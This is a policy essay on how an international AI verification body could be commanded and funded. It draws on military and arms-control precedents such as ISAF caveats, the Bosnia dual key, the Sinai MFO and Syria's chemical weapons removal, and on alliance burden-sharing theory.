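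NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2014. ISAF formally had a single commander, but governments limited his authority through national caveats, which are restrictions on what their own personnel may do under multinational command. *Comparing Caveats*, by Saideman and Auerswald, reports between 50 and 80 known restrictions, and nobody knew how many more were unwritten. Every contingent had an officer who held its "red card" and could refuse an operation on the government's behalf.

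Their account draws on about 85 interviews with officials and officers, including two former ISAF commanders. Germany largely kept its troops in the north, which was fairly peaceful at first. German officers who trained an Afghan battalion had to stay behind when it left to fight in another region. Until 2009, German soldiers were also not allowed to shoot at attackers who had started to retreat or change position. France kept its regular troops in Kabul until 2007. A French training team could follow its Afghan battalion elsewhere only with permission from Paris, and Canadian officers recalled that the team once arrived about 24 hours late for an important operation.

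Because of Canada's restrictions, Rick Hillier, the Canadian general who commanded all of ISAF in 2004, had little authority over the Canadians in it. They answered to a Canadian colonel who had strict instructions, and if Hillier disagreed with the colonel he had to telephone Ottawa. He often used other countries' troops instead. In 2005 Hillier became head of the Canadian armed forces and gave his officers in Afghanistan much more freedom. One of them, David Fraser, said he had to tell his superiors what he did but did not need their approval.

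Saideman and Auerswald attribute such differences to who makes the decision at home. In a coalition government, the party least keen on a mission can demand conditions before it agrees to send troops. The conditions are hard to remove because several parties must consent. Where one person decides, such as a president or the prime minister of a single-party government, the restrictions depend on that person's experience. Tight limits had frustrated Hillier in the Balkans and Afghanistan. His predecessor worried more about how his troops behaved, because of a scandal in Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death.

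One study compared 16 countries that each had at least 500 soldiers in Afghanistan. Of the eight it classed as having coalition governments, all but Denmark imposed significant restrictions on their troops. In the other group, the United States, Britain and Poland imposed few restrictions, Spain and Romania imposed many, Australia fell in between, and Canada and France relaxed theirs over time. The pattern is a little weaker than it looks, because the study counts Turkey in the coalition group although its own table shows that a single party had governed Turkey since 2002. Moving Turkey would leave six of seven countries in the coalition group with significant restrictions and give the other group three countries with tight restrictions.

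Other explanations, such as public opinion, the threat of terrorism and military culture, fit less well. Only 21% of Poles supported the mission on average, yet Polish troops had few restrictions. Spain had lost 191 people to a terrorist attack in 2004 and still restricted its troops tightly. National military culture is usually slow to change, but Canada's rules changed within a year or so. *NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014) extended the study to more than 250 interviews and again found that coalition governments faced different pressures at home than presidents and single-party governments did.

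Inspectors lent to an AI body could easily come with caveats too. A government might forbid its inspectors to enter military data centres, read a company's training code, or sign a report before officials at home had seen it. Germany and the Netherlands, which usually have coalition governments, would probably attach conditions and be slow to drop them. The study covers only democracies, so it gives no basis for predicting what China would do. Stated caveats are a nuisance, but the head of the body could plan around them by sending someone else. Senior officers in Afghanistan found unstated caveats worse, because a commander might discover them only during an operation. An AI body could require members to declare every restriction in writing before it accepts their inspectors, and could send home any inspector who invoked an undeclared one on site.

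This would not remove the second chain of command. UNSCOM's inspectors, who were on loan from governments, had the same divided loyalties, and even an inspector employed directly by the body could get instructions from an official at home.

### Two keys in Bosnia

A Massey University thesis, *Fighting against allies* (2014), describes caveats as an increasingly common practice and links them to security crises in Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo. Commanders in Bosnia also had to satisfy both the United Nations, which had peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO, which had aircraft overhead. From 1993 NATO could use air power to support the peacekeepers only if both organisations consented, an arrangement officials called the dual key. Civilians held the UN key, at first the Secretary-General and later Yasushi Akashi, the special representative to whom he delegated the decision.

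NATO's pilots could fly home after a strike, but the UN's lightly armed troops were scattered across territory that Bosnian Serb forces could reach. After NATO air strikes in May 1995, those forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage, and UN officials became even more reluctant to approve strikes.

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, which the Security Council had declared a safe area. The Dutch peacekeepers there asked for air support several times, but some of their requests never got past UN headquarters. On the evening of 10 July the UN force commander, Bernard Janvier, who had also commanded Americans in Iraq, decided against an air attack. NATO aircraft dropped a few bombs on the afternoon of 11 July, when the town was already falling, and called off further attacks after the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch hostages. Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 Bosnian men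 and boys. The dual key was not solely to blame, since the peacekeepers were few and badly supplied, and much of the delay arose inside the UN.

Governments then moved the UN key, its power to approve air strikes, from civilian officials to military commanders, and the UN withdrew its most exposed troops. On 28 August a mortar attack killed 43 people at a Sarajevo market. The British general Rupert Smith approved strikes for the UN in Janvier's absence, and the American admiral Leighton Smith approved them for NATO. NATO began a large bombing campaign within two days of the attack.

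The dual key did not rule out action, since both organisations still had to consent in August and did. The UN's consent now rested with someone willing to give it, and his troops had less to fear from reprisals. The generals at Ypres also needed each other's approval, and they got it because both wanted to stop the same attack. How well a rule of joint consent works seems to depend on how far the parties already agree about what to do.

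The dual key over challenge inspections in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would be harder to use than the one in Bosnia, where neither keyholder was the target of the action. If the suspected site were in China or the United States, one of the keyholders would be the suspect. Members could avoid some refusals by agreeing in advance on events that trigger a visit automatically, such as an unexplained gap in a country's chip count.

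### One director in the Sinai

The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which has operated in the Sinai since 1982, is much closer to an inspectorate. In their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt and Israel accepted limits on troops and weapons near their border. Egypt could keep one division of up to 22,000 soldiers in the western Sinai, with progressively lighter forces toward the east, and Israel could keep four infantry battalions in a strip on its own side. They expected the UN to supervise these limits. But on 18 May 1981 the Security Council reported that it could not agree to send a force, according to a 1995 report by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. On 3 August, Egypt and Israel signed a protocol that set up the MFO as their own organisation.

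The MFO's Director General serves a four-year term and is responsible for the whole organisation. According to the MFO, the duties include strategic planning, relations with governments, general management and determining treaty violations. Egypt and Israel together chose the first Director General, a retired American diplomat named Leamon Hunt, who then appointed a military commander with their approval. According to the MFO's *News & Media*, the Director General in 2025 was Elizabeth Dibble, and the force commander was an Australian, Major General Michael Garraway. The soldiers come from several countries and watch the zone nearest the border.

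A separate unit of civilian observers checks the limits. Under the protocol, the MFO must verify compliance at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of any request from either party. If it confirms a violation, the party responsible has 48 hours to correct it. The observers mostly look for troops, tanks and fortifications, which are about as easy to count as chips and easier to count than training operations.

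The Multinational Force and Observers monitors the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but it provided all of the observers, 40% of the troops and a third of the budget when the GAO's *Peacekeeping* (2004) reviewed the organisation. This is unified command with a lead state that is outside the treaty. Neither Egypt nor Israel has to let the other's officials into its bases, and each can ask the same director to investigate the other.

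The United States agreed to pay 60% of the start-up costs of the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), and the U.S. Code capped its share at that level for the period to September 1982. Since then the country has pledged a third of annual operating costs, subject to approval by Congress. According to the MFO, Egypt and Israel must share equally any expenses that other sources do not cover, and in the 2025 financial year the three countries provided equal funding. Smaller donors, including Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand, also contributed. Some donors restrict how the MFO may use their money. The MFO's *Financial Information* records that Japan funds food and civilian salaries, while Norway helps pay for the civilian observers.

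The two inspected states therefore pay most of the cost of their own inspection, in equal shares, although Israel has long been much richer per person than Egypt. Equal payment gives neither a claim to more influence over the director. A similar rule could suit the United States and China, which could each afford half the budget of an AI inspectorate. It would be harder to apply to a body that also included small countries.

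A severe insurgency in the Sinai later tested the arrangement. The Middle East Institute describes the MFO, then 1,667 strong, as a nearly unarmed observing force caught in a rebellion led by Islamic State. Egypt needed more troops and heavier weapons there than the treaty allowed, and Israel agreed to them because it also wanted the rebels defeated. The institute considered the MFO's mandate to be in shreds, but the peace held, and both governments kept the organisation. An AI agreement would also need a way to authorise exceptions, perhaps for a large medical or defensive project, so that a sensible departure from the limit did not count as a violation.

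The success of the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in Sinai depends heavily on the United States, which gives Egypt and Israel large amounts of aid and has good relations with both armies. Egypt and Israel also wanted their peace treaty to last. No outside power has comparable influence over Washington and Beijing. Singapore or Switzerland might provide observers whom both governments would accept, but neither could offer enough money or protection to make cheating unattractive.

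### A coordinator for Syria's chemical weapons

The joint mission to remove Syria's chemical weapons depended on states for almost everything it used. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a removal plan, which the Security Council endorsed in September. The UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, set up the mission under a single coordinator, the Dutch UN official Sigrid Kaag.

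Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its own forces had to pack and drive them to the port of Latakia during a civil war, using trucks from Russia and containers and other equipment from the United States. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the chemicals, and warships from Denmark, Norway, Britain, Russia and China protected the cargo ships. Italy provided a port for transferring the most dangerous chemicals to an American vessel, the Cape Ray, which neutralised them at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States handled the rest.

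Kaag directed the overall plan, but each government kept command of what it had lent, so she could not give orders to a Danish captain or a Russian admiral. The operation therefore had one head for planning and reporting, and something close to parallel command at sea. It worked largely because each contributor had one well-defined job.

The operation still ran late. The most dangerous chemicals should have left Syria by the end of 2013 and the others by 5 February 2014. The first cargo sailed on 7 January, and less than 5% of the stockpile had left by the end of that month. Syria blamed the fighting and asked for more equipment, while American officials accused it of stalling. The last declared chemicals left Latakia on 23 June. The Cape Ray finished neutralising about 600 tonnes in August, and the joint mission closed at the end of September. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that the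 last of the declared chemicals had been destroyed, about 18 months after the original deadline.

Contributions in kind make delays more likely when each task depends on the one before. Suppose five states each supply one step, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. If their delays are independent, all five will be ready on time only 59% of the time. A second, equally reliable supplier for every step would raise this to about 95%. An AI body could therefore ask two members to provide each essential service, such as satellite pictures or a centre for re-running declared work. It could not duplicate the host, however, and in Syria the host caused much of the delay.

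The larger failure concerned what Syria had not declared. In 2014 the OPCW formed a team to check the declaration, and over the following years the team found traces of undeclared nerve agents and evidence of undeclared research and production. Syria amended its declaration many times. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

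Kaag's mission was assigned to remove the declared stockpile and did so, probably saving many lives. Better coordination of the ships would not have found the hidden weapons. States could copy her model to count, transport or switch off declared chips, but they would need a different arrangement, with its own staff and intelligence, to look for undeclared ones.

### Allies against an enemy, rivals inspecting each other

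Most of the evidence on military command comes from partners who shared an enemy, and even rivals can cooperate when they share one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a naval force against Somali pirates that Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and Pakistan commanded in turn in 2010. The force also coordinated with the Chinese, Russian and Indian navies. In Syria, too, Chinese and Russian warships worked beside those of NATO members. Neither operation required anyone to search a Chinese or American ship, whereas the members of an AI verification body would have to inspect each other.

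Germany placed caveats, or national restrictions, on how its soldiers could be used in Afghanistan, mainly to avoid casualties and political trouble at home. ISAF could send Canadian or American troops to the south in their place. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may be hiding the violation they came to find, and no other member can grant access in its place. An AI verification body can therefore work around restrictions on the people a government lends, but not restrictions on the sites it lets others see. Members would need to settle restrictions on access in the agreement itself, site by site if necessary.

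Commanders in battle also learn fairly quickly whether their arrangements work. Joffre and Sir John French improved theirs within weeks because they could see where the line had held. Inspectors who miss a hidden training run find nothing, just as they would in a country that was complying, so an AI verification body could run badly for years without noticing. The best available substitute for battlefield feedback is probably a test in which a member secretly arranges a harmless breach, with the knowledge of a few officials on both sides, to see whether the inspectors find it.

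The military case for a single commander rests largely on speed, since an enemy can act while a committee deliberates. For inspectors, speed matters mainly between the decision to visit and the moment they secure the records. During those hours one person should be able to direct everyone on the team, whatever their nationality, as General Luck could direct the French division until it had taken As Salman. A single commander is much less necessary afterwards. Analysts can take weeks to compare chip counts and power readings, and a commander's authority over the inspectors gives a rival government little reason to accept the result. The truce commissions in Vietnam, whose members came from opposing camps, had great difficulty agreeing even on what they had seen.

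Governments could still recall their inspectors, as an American president can recall troops. Members could at least make a recall visible by requiring a government that withdraws an inspector during an inspection to say so in writing and to leave the inspector's notes and measurements with the team.

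## Who pays, and what the largest payer gains

A government can withhold money from a joint body even more quietly than it can recall inspectors, simply by paying late. The money is also hard to raise. If one member pays to inspect a data centre and shares the result, the others learn as much as the payer did. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because its provider cannot easily exclude anyone and serving one more beneficiary costs almost nothing. A body could hide its reports from members that do not pay, but those members would still be safer if fewer forbidden training runs took place.

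### Three states and one budget

Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains why large allies spend a larger share of their income on common defence than small ones, without assuming that they are more generous. In the model, each government spends until another dollar would buy it less than a dollar's worth of protection, ignoring the benefit to its allies.

The same reasoning applies to an inspectorate. Suppose three states together spend G million dollars a year on verification. State A values the result at 60 ln G million dollars, state B at 30 ln G million and state C at 10 ln G million. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as G grows, as the value of extra inspections probably would. One more million dollars of spending is worth 60/G million to A, 30/G million to B and 10/G million to C. Acting alone, A would spend $60 million, B $30 million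 and C $10 million, because at those amounts the last million is worth what it costs.

When the three states form a body, those sums do not add up to $100 million a year. At that total, the last million is worth only $0.6 million to A, so A cuts its contribution until the total falls to $60 million. Another million would then be worth $0.5 million to B and $0.17 million to C, so neither pays anything. A bears the whole cost and gets 60% of the benefit. But the three states together value another million at $100/G million, so they should spend $100 million between them. Stopping at $60 million leaves them about $11 million a year worse off.

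A might ask B and C for what look like fair shares, $30 million and $10 million. Both would refuse, because B would end up about $15 million worse off than if it kept free-riding, and C about $5 million worse off. A better offer is for A to keep paying the first $60 million and for the states to split only the extra $40 million, in proportion to how much each benefits from it.

| $ million a year | Spends alone | Pays in the body, with no deal | Pays if all share the extra 40 | Gain from the deal |
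|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 60 | 60 | 84 | 6.6 |
| State B | 30 | 0 | 12 | 3.3 |
| State C | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1.1 |

All three now gain, even though A pays more than before. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended this kind of arrangement, in which each member pays an agreed percentage of the cost of every additional unit. They thought appeals to fairness were useless and divisive, because the small allies served their own interests by contributing little, just as the large ally did by contributing a lot.

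The percentages also affect whether members agree on the budget. If A pays 60% of each extra million, B 30% and C 10%, all three want the same total, 100 million. If they split each extra million equally, A wants 180 million, B wants 90 million and C wants 30 million, and they will argue over every budget. The first split is hard to set because only B knows how much it values verification, and B pays less if it claims not to care.

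This example is the extreme form of the theory. It leaves out that a state with free protection is in effect richer and may spend part of the difference on more protection. Once Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for that, small allies could pay something, though still less than their share. They also wrote that the imbalance can disappear when governments are in serious danger, because they may then not cut back at all when an ally does more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength was growing. A frightening AI accident might have a similar effect on contributions for as long as the fear lasted.

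### What NATO's accounts show

In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 allies, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence (0 would mean no relation and 1 identical rankings). This is moderate evidence from a small group, though the correlation was statistically significant. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but the second-largest share, 7.7%. It was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which gave it a separate reason to keep a large army.

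NATO's shared pipelines and depots offer a useful comparison, because the allies negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. By the figures Olson and Zeckhauser used for 1960, the United States had 63% of the allies' combined income and did 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of the cost of the shared facilities. Smaller allies paid a larger share of their income toward these facilities than bigger ones did. The negotiated shares only partly explain this pattern, because the facilities were also in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries.

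Later researchers disagree about how common free-riding is. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign that poor allies were free-riding on rich ones between 1999 and 2009, and the first evidence of it in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence of it from 2011 to 2017, after a long period beginning in 1967 when it was rare. Beyond NATO, Joshua Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's total economic output were free-riding.

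The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Those above test whether small members spend a smaller share of their income. Others test whether a member spends less when its allies spend more, which could happen whatever its size. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, counted foreign aid and peacekeeping as well as military budgets and found that members did spend less when their allies spent more. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, found that if all its allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the average member cuts its own by about 0.02% in the same year, but by a cumulative 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years. An AI body might likewise look well funded for its first few budgets and only later find that members had reduced their contributions.

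Todd Sandler, a co-author of several of these studies, has long explained the changes by the private benefits of military spending. The American nuclear threat protected every ally at once. From the late 1960s NATO relied more on conventional troops, who mainly protect the country where they are stationed, so an ally that neglected its own army was worse defended. Olson and Zeckhauser had concluded from the same idea that allies who distrust one another may contribute more, because each also gains a private benefit.

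Rivalry between members should make the body somewhat easier to fund. The United States would pay to inspect Chinese data centres even if nobody else did, because it wants the evidence itself, and China would pay to inspect American ones for the same reason. Third countries are more likely to free-ride, since they benefit from both sets of inspections. But members acting in their own interest would pay for the inspections they want. Neither rival has much reason to fund the archive, the training courses or visits to minor sites in friendly countries, so the body would also need contributions that its members could not earmark.

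### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Olson and Zeckhauser treated defence as a total to which every dollar adds. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work like that. If each member's effort is xᵢ and the benefit all of them enjoy is X, there are at least three possible rules:

- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest xᵢ
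- best shot: X = the largest xᵢ

Dikes around a low island are a weakest-link good if each resident maintains one stretch, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, since one laboratory's success serves everybody. Hirshleifer showed that members underprovide weakest-link goods much less than goods that depend on the sum of contributions, and underprovide best-shot goods more. Weakest-link goods do better because nobody can rely on a neighbour's extra effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games based on all three types, one after another within each round, and the results strongly supported the theory.

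This is less reassuring when members are very unequal. Suppose that A, B and C must each guard their own stretch, and that they value the lowest level of effort among them, X, at 60 ln X, 30 ln X and 10 ln X respectively, as before. C stops at 10, which sets the level for everyone, although about 33 each would be best for the three together. If A pays the whole cost of raising C's effort from 10 to 30, and A and B raise their own to match, A is still about $26 million better off. A rich member can therefore gain by funding a poor member's customs office.

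A verification body would have to provide goods of all three kinds. The assignments below are inferences from the theory.

| Task | What sets the result | Likely failure | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and visiting declared sites | Sum of efforts | Small members leave it to the largest | Fixed percentages of a common budget |
| Reporting chip imports and new data centres | Weakest effort | The least interested member sets the level | A fund that pays for poorer members' work |
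| Guarding secrets collected from inspected sites | Weakest effort | One careless member exposes everybody | A common standard that members meet before they get access |
| Designing a tamper-resistant meter | Best effort | Everyone waits for somebody else | One large project with a budget of its own |
| Obtaining the decisive lead on a hidden site | Best effort | Members assume that another will look | Paid searches by several members, and rewards for informants |

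The meter does not fit the best-shot category perfectly, because both rivals have to trust it. The project would therefore need engineers from both sides from the start, which makes it slower and more expensive than an ordinary best-shot good.

### Assessed shares, gifts and unpaid bills

Most international bodies start from the UN's scale for assessed contributions. The UN General Assembly set the current scale for 2025 to 2027 and asks that it reflect members' capacity to pay. Afghanistan owes 0.005% of the UN's regular budget and Algeria 0.087%. The United States owes 22%, the maximum allowed, and China owes about 20%.

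The three big inspectorates adapt that scale to their own membership. Each year the IAEA's General Conference approves a new list of shares, such as the *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which is a little over €400 million. More than a third of that budget goes to safeguards. The chemical-weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, spends roughly €80 million a year. The organisation preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, the CTBTO, spends about $130 million a year, much of it on a worldwide network of sensors.

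The CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear tests, is the most interesting precedent for AI because governments fund it even though its treaty is not in force. The United States and China both help pay for the monitoring, though they have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Governments could fund an AI registry or a meter project on similar terms before they agree on any limit on training.

Besides their assessed shares, members make voluntary contributions of money, staff or equipment, which they can withdraw. These suit a single purchase such as a laboratory better than inspections, because inspectors need salaries every month and donors can attach conditions. The IAEA's budget for 2026 and 2027 lists activities that the regular budget does not cover, and the agency found only €4.4 million in savings to reinvest.

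Assessed money is safer in principle, but members pay late or not at all. According to AllMind's unofficial summary of an IAEA report, overdue contributions were roughly €135 million in late 2025, and the shortfall could threaten the payroll. If that is right, members owed about a third of a year's regular budget. The usual penalty is mild. A member loses its vote at the IAEA or the OPCW once its debt reaches two years' contributions, so a state assessed for a quarter of the budget can withhold nearly half a year's total income before it loses its vote.

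The United States has used its position as the largest payer to lower its share of the UN budget. In the 1990s it built up large debts to the UN, and Congress would pay much of the money only if the American share was reduced. In December 2000 the General Assembly cut the maximum share for any member from 25% to 22%. The United States has also paid selectively. In 2001 the Bush administration kept funding the CTBTO's sensors but stopped funding its preparations for on-site inspections, so the largest payer was deciding which kind of verification the organisation could develop.

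Olson and Zeckhauser expected large members to be poor bargainers because the largest ally values the common good most, so it would hurt itself most by withholding its share, and it has little to win from small partners. In the UN episode, the United States bargained successfully, probably because Congress did not much mind if the UN ran short. The lead state in an AI body would have the same leverage if it cared little about the evidence, but its threat to stop paying would be much less convincing if it badly wanted to know what its rival was training.

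Recent American policy makes non-payment a serious possibility. President Trump withdrew the United States from the World Health Organization, effective January 2026, and in the same month ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies and arrangements. The 66 included the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their weapons imports and exports, but not the IAEA, the OPCW or the CTBTO.

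An AI body could protect itself against unpaid contributions at fairly low cost by collecting them a year in advance, suspending a member's vote and access to reports after six months of arrears, and holding a reserve as large as the biggest annual share. If the United States and China each paid 40% of the budget, a reserve of that size would keep the inspectors working for a year after either country stopped paying.

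### What governments spend on testing AI now

National budgets for AI testing are small and bear little relation to the size of each country's industry. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. They also cite Stanford's AI Index, which lists 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends nearly fifty times as much relative to national income.

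The theory of alliances predicts that the larger ally will pay for the smaller, but here Britain is paying for the United States. Britain may be buying things for itself, such as expertise, early access to models and a reputation that gets its officials invited to important discussions. American companies also do much of their own testing, which does not appear in a government budget. An effective test is also partly a best-shot good, because once British researchers have published a way to measure a dangerous skill, American officials can use it without paying to develop it again.

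China has no single body like either of these. According to Lee and Hedlin, several agencies share supervision, some lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. The two countries that matter most would therefore bring few experienced public officials to a joint inspectorate, and its early budgets would have to pay to train more.

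The cost of the inspectorate itself looks modest beside the cost of what it would inspect. Keeping four people on duty at each of 100 sites would take 1,200 inspectors. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, including travel and support, they would cost $300 million a year. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reproduces projections that put the leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The inspectors would therefore cost about a quarter of one such run in 2026 and a twentieth in 2028. Secure chips and a trusted centre for re-running work would add a good deal, but cost would not be what stopped states from agreeing on a body of this size.

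### Charging states, laboratories or chip owners

If states pay, they must choose a scale of contributions, and the two obvious ones would lead to very different bills. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. In October 2025, that meant the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

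| Share of a $300 million budget | By UN percentages | By AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $66 million | $225 million |
| China | $60 million | $45 million |

China would pay nearly as much as the United States under the UN's percentages, but only a fifth as much if members paid in proportion to their chips. Chip counts better reflect how much inspection work each country creates, but the available figures are unreliable because they cover only a small part of the roughly 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI thinks exist. Billing by declared chips would also reward countries for under-declaring, as the inspection quotas in the CFE treaty did. Equal shares for the two largest members, like those Egypt and Israel pay in the Sinai, would avoid the need to count chips.

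The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another model. A state that owns chemical weapons pays to destroy them and, unless members decide otherwise, pays for the inspectors who verify the destruction. This puts the cost on the states that created the need for inspections, but it also made the treaty's inspection body, the OPCW, financially dependent on the states it was inspecting. Their late payments contributed to a cash shortage in 2001 that forced the OPCW to reduce inspections.

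Laboratories could afford to pay, and their governments might prefer it. But a company that hires its own inspector can replace one who finds too much. For American audits, Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry body or a public agency choose and pay the auditors. An international body needs that separation even more. It could let governments recover the cost from their companies through any tax they chose, as long as each state remained liable for the full amount.

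A charge on each chip as it leaves the factory is the strongest option. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so the charge would be simple to collect and would not depend on anyone's declaration. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement implies a price of about $31,000 for an H100, so a 1% charge on a million of them would raise about $310 million. Each payment would also create a record of the chip and its buyer. Buyers who only run finished models would complain, with some reason, that they were paying to police other people's training. A more serious objection is that the money would pass through the country where the chips are made, which for most advanced chips is Taiwan, and that country's government could stop the payments. China would also make a growing number of its own chips, and the collector could not charge for those unless Beijing agreed to take part.

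### What countries without frontier laboratories could supply

Most members would have no frontier training runs to inspect and little money to give. Among them, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could admit observers to the factories that make chips, memory and lithography machines. The body could not work without this access, which would be worth more than any money they were likely to contribute.

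Middle-sized states could also lend computing power to re-run samples of declared work. Abecassis and colleagues want these states to pool their resources and build frontier models of their own, and the same machines could be used for both. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 processors. If each performs like an H100 in training, Jupiter could repeat one thousandth of a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three hours. The European Union also plans five larger centres by 2027, with more than 100,000 chips each. China might still distrust a machine full of American chips, even one in Germany. And if these countries built frontier models together, their own laboratory would need inspecting too.

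Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of the 87 presumably work for American companies, so the figure is a better guide to where a verification body could recruit than to how many researchers would join.

Poorer countries face harder limits. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, that the United States has almost half the world's data centres, and that many universities in Africa, Asia and Latin America lack the computers and specialist teachers for advanced work. They also describe growing centres of AI work in cities such as Bangalore, São Paulo, Johannesburg and Lagos. A verification body could hire technicians there to count chips and read meters.

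The most valuable contribution from these countries may be accurate customs records. A government that wanted to hide 10,000 chips would need only one place with cheap power and few officials to ask questions. Because reporting is only as reliable as the least reliable member's records, the largest members should want to pay for it themselves. A few million dollars for customs staff and a shared database would cost far less than searching for the site later. Okolo and Raji object that rich countries usually write the rules for AI and leave others to adopt them. A government left to adopt others' rules might take the money and do the minimum unless it could also see the reports that its records helped produce.

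Countries that contribute access, machines or records will want credit for them against their bills. The body would have to set prices in advance. Otherwise the Netherlands, for example, could value the factory access it gives observers at whatever it owed. The body would also need to limit these credits, perhaps to half of each member's share, because it needs cash to pay inspectors' salaries.

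## How unequal contributions change the credibility of promises

Each member of a verification body promises to obey the limits on training, to keep funding and staffing the body, and to act against a violator, for example by refusing to sell it chips. A large contribution, such as half the budget or most of the satellites, can give the other members good evidence that a member will keep one of these promises but no evidence that it will keep another.

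A large financial contribution suggests that a government wants the body to survive, but it isn't evidence that the government will obey the limits in its own data centres. A government planning a secret training run would gladly pay to inspect its rivals, because it would like to be the only one cheating. A small country without frontier laboratories, by contrast, can easily obey the limits, but it might break its promise to punish violators if the accused country is its largest customer.

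### Money spent and hands tied

The United States had a similar difficulty after 1945, when it wanted others to believe that it would go to war over distant interests. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more credible by limiting their own freedom to back out (Reiter 2025, *Introduction*).

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways a leader can show that a promise is serious. The leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, which can't be recovered whatever happens next. Or the leader can tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the promise isn't kept. The usual example of tying hands is punishment by the public at home, which political scientists call audience costs.

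Suppose a government spends $200 million on a school for inspectors and puts another $200 million into a deposit that it forfeits if it leaves the body. Paying for the school shows that the government cared about verification at the time, but the money is a sunk cost, so the government loses nothing more on the school if it leaves two years later. The deposit still gives it a reason to stay, because it would lose that $200 million by leaving.

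Most of what a lead state gives an inspectorate is a sunk cost, such as salaries already paid, finished buildings and satellites in orbit. A new president who cares less about verification would have little reason to keep paying. A lead state's past spending is therefore weaker evidence of what it will do after the next election than of what it wanted when it spent the money.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff by paying for a signal and then failing to act when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon finds it puzzling that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes a criticism by Branislav Slantchev that may help explain why. Mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once.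 Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, which includes both effects.

The greater risk of war matters for the promise to punish. A president who has told voters that any violation will bring sanctions has made the threat more believable, but will find it harder to back down if the evidence turns out to come from a faulty power meter. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs country by country and found that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, because they commit it to stand firm and so push its opponent to back down. A lead state with high audience costs might be a convincing enforcer but also quick to accuse.

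The sacrifice that best supports a promise to obey is the one a leading developer makes by stopping training. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the disadvantages of their draft agreement. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. A government that gives up such a lead sacrifices much more than one that had no lead. But others can credit the sacrifice only if they can check that the training has stopped, so it must be verified before it can support any trust in the verifier.

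### What a leader's sacrifice buys

Economic sanctions offer some evidence on this because they usually have a lead state too. One government organises the sanctions, while others would prefer to keep trading and let the organiser bear the cost. In Lisa Martin's *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), the leader wins partners by linking sanctions to another issue, through threats or side payments. The partners have to believe that the leader will follow through. They have more reason to believe it if the leader has chosen sanctions that are expensive for itself, or has taken the matter to an international institution, because it would then face higher audience costs if it went back on its word.

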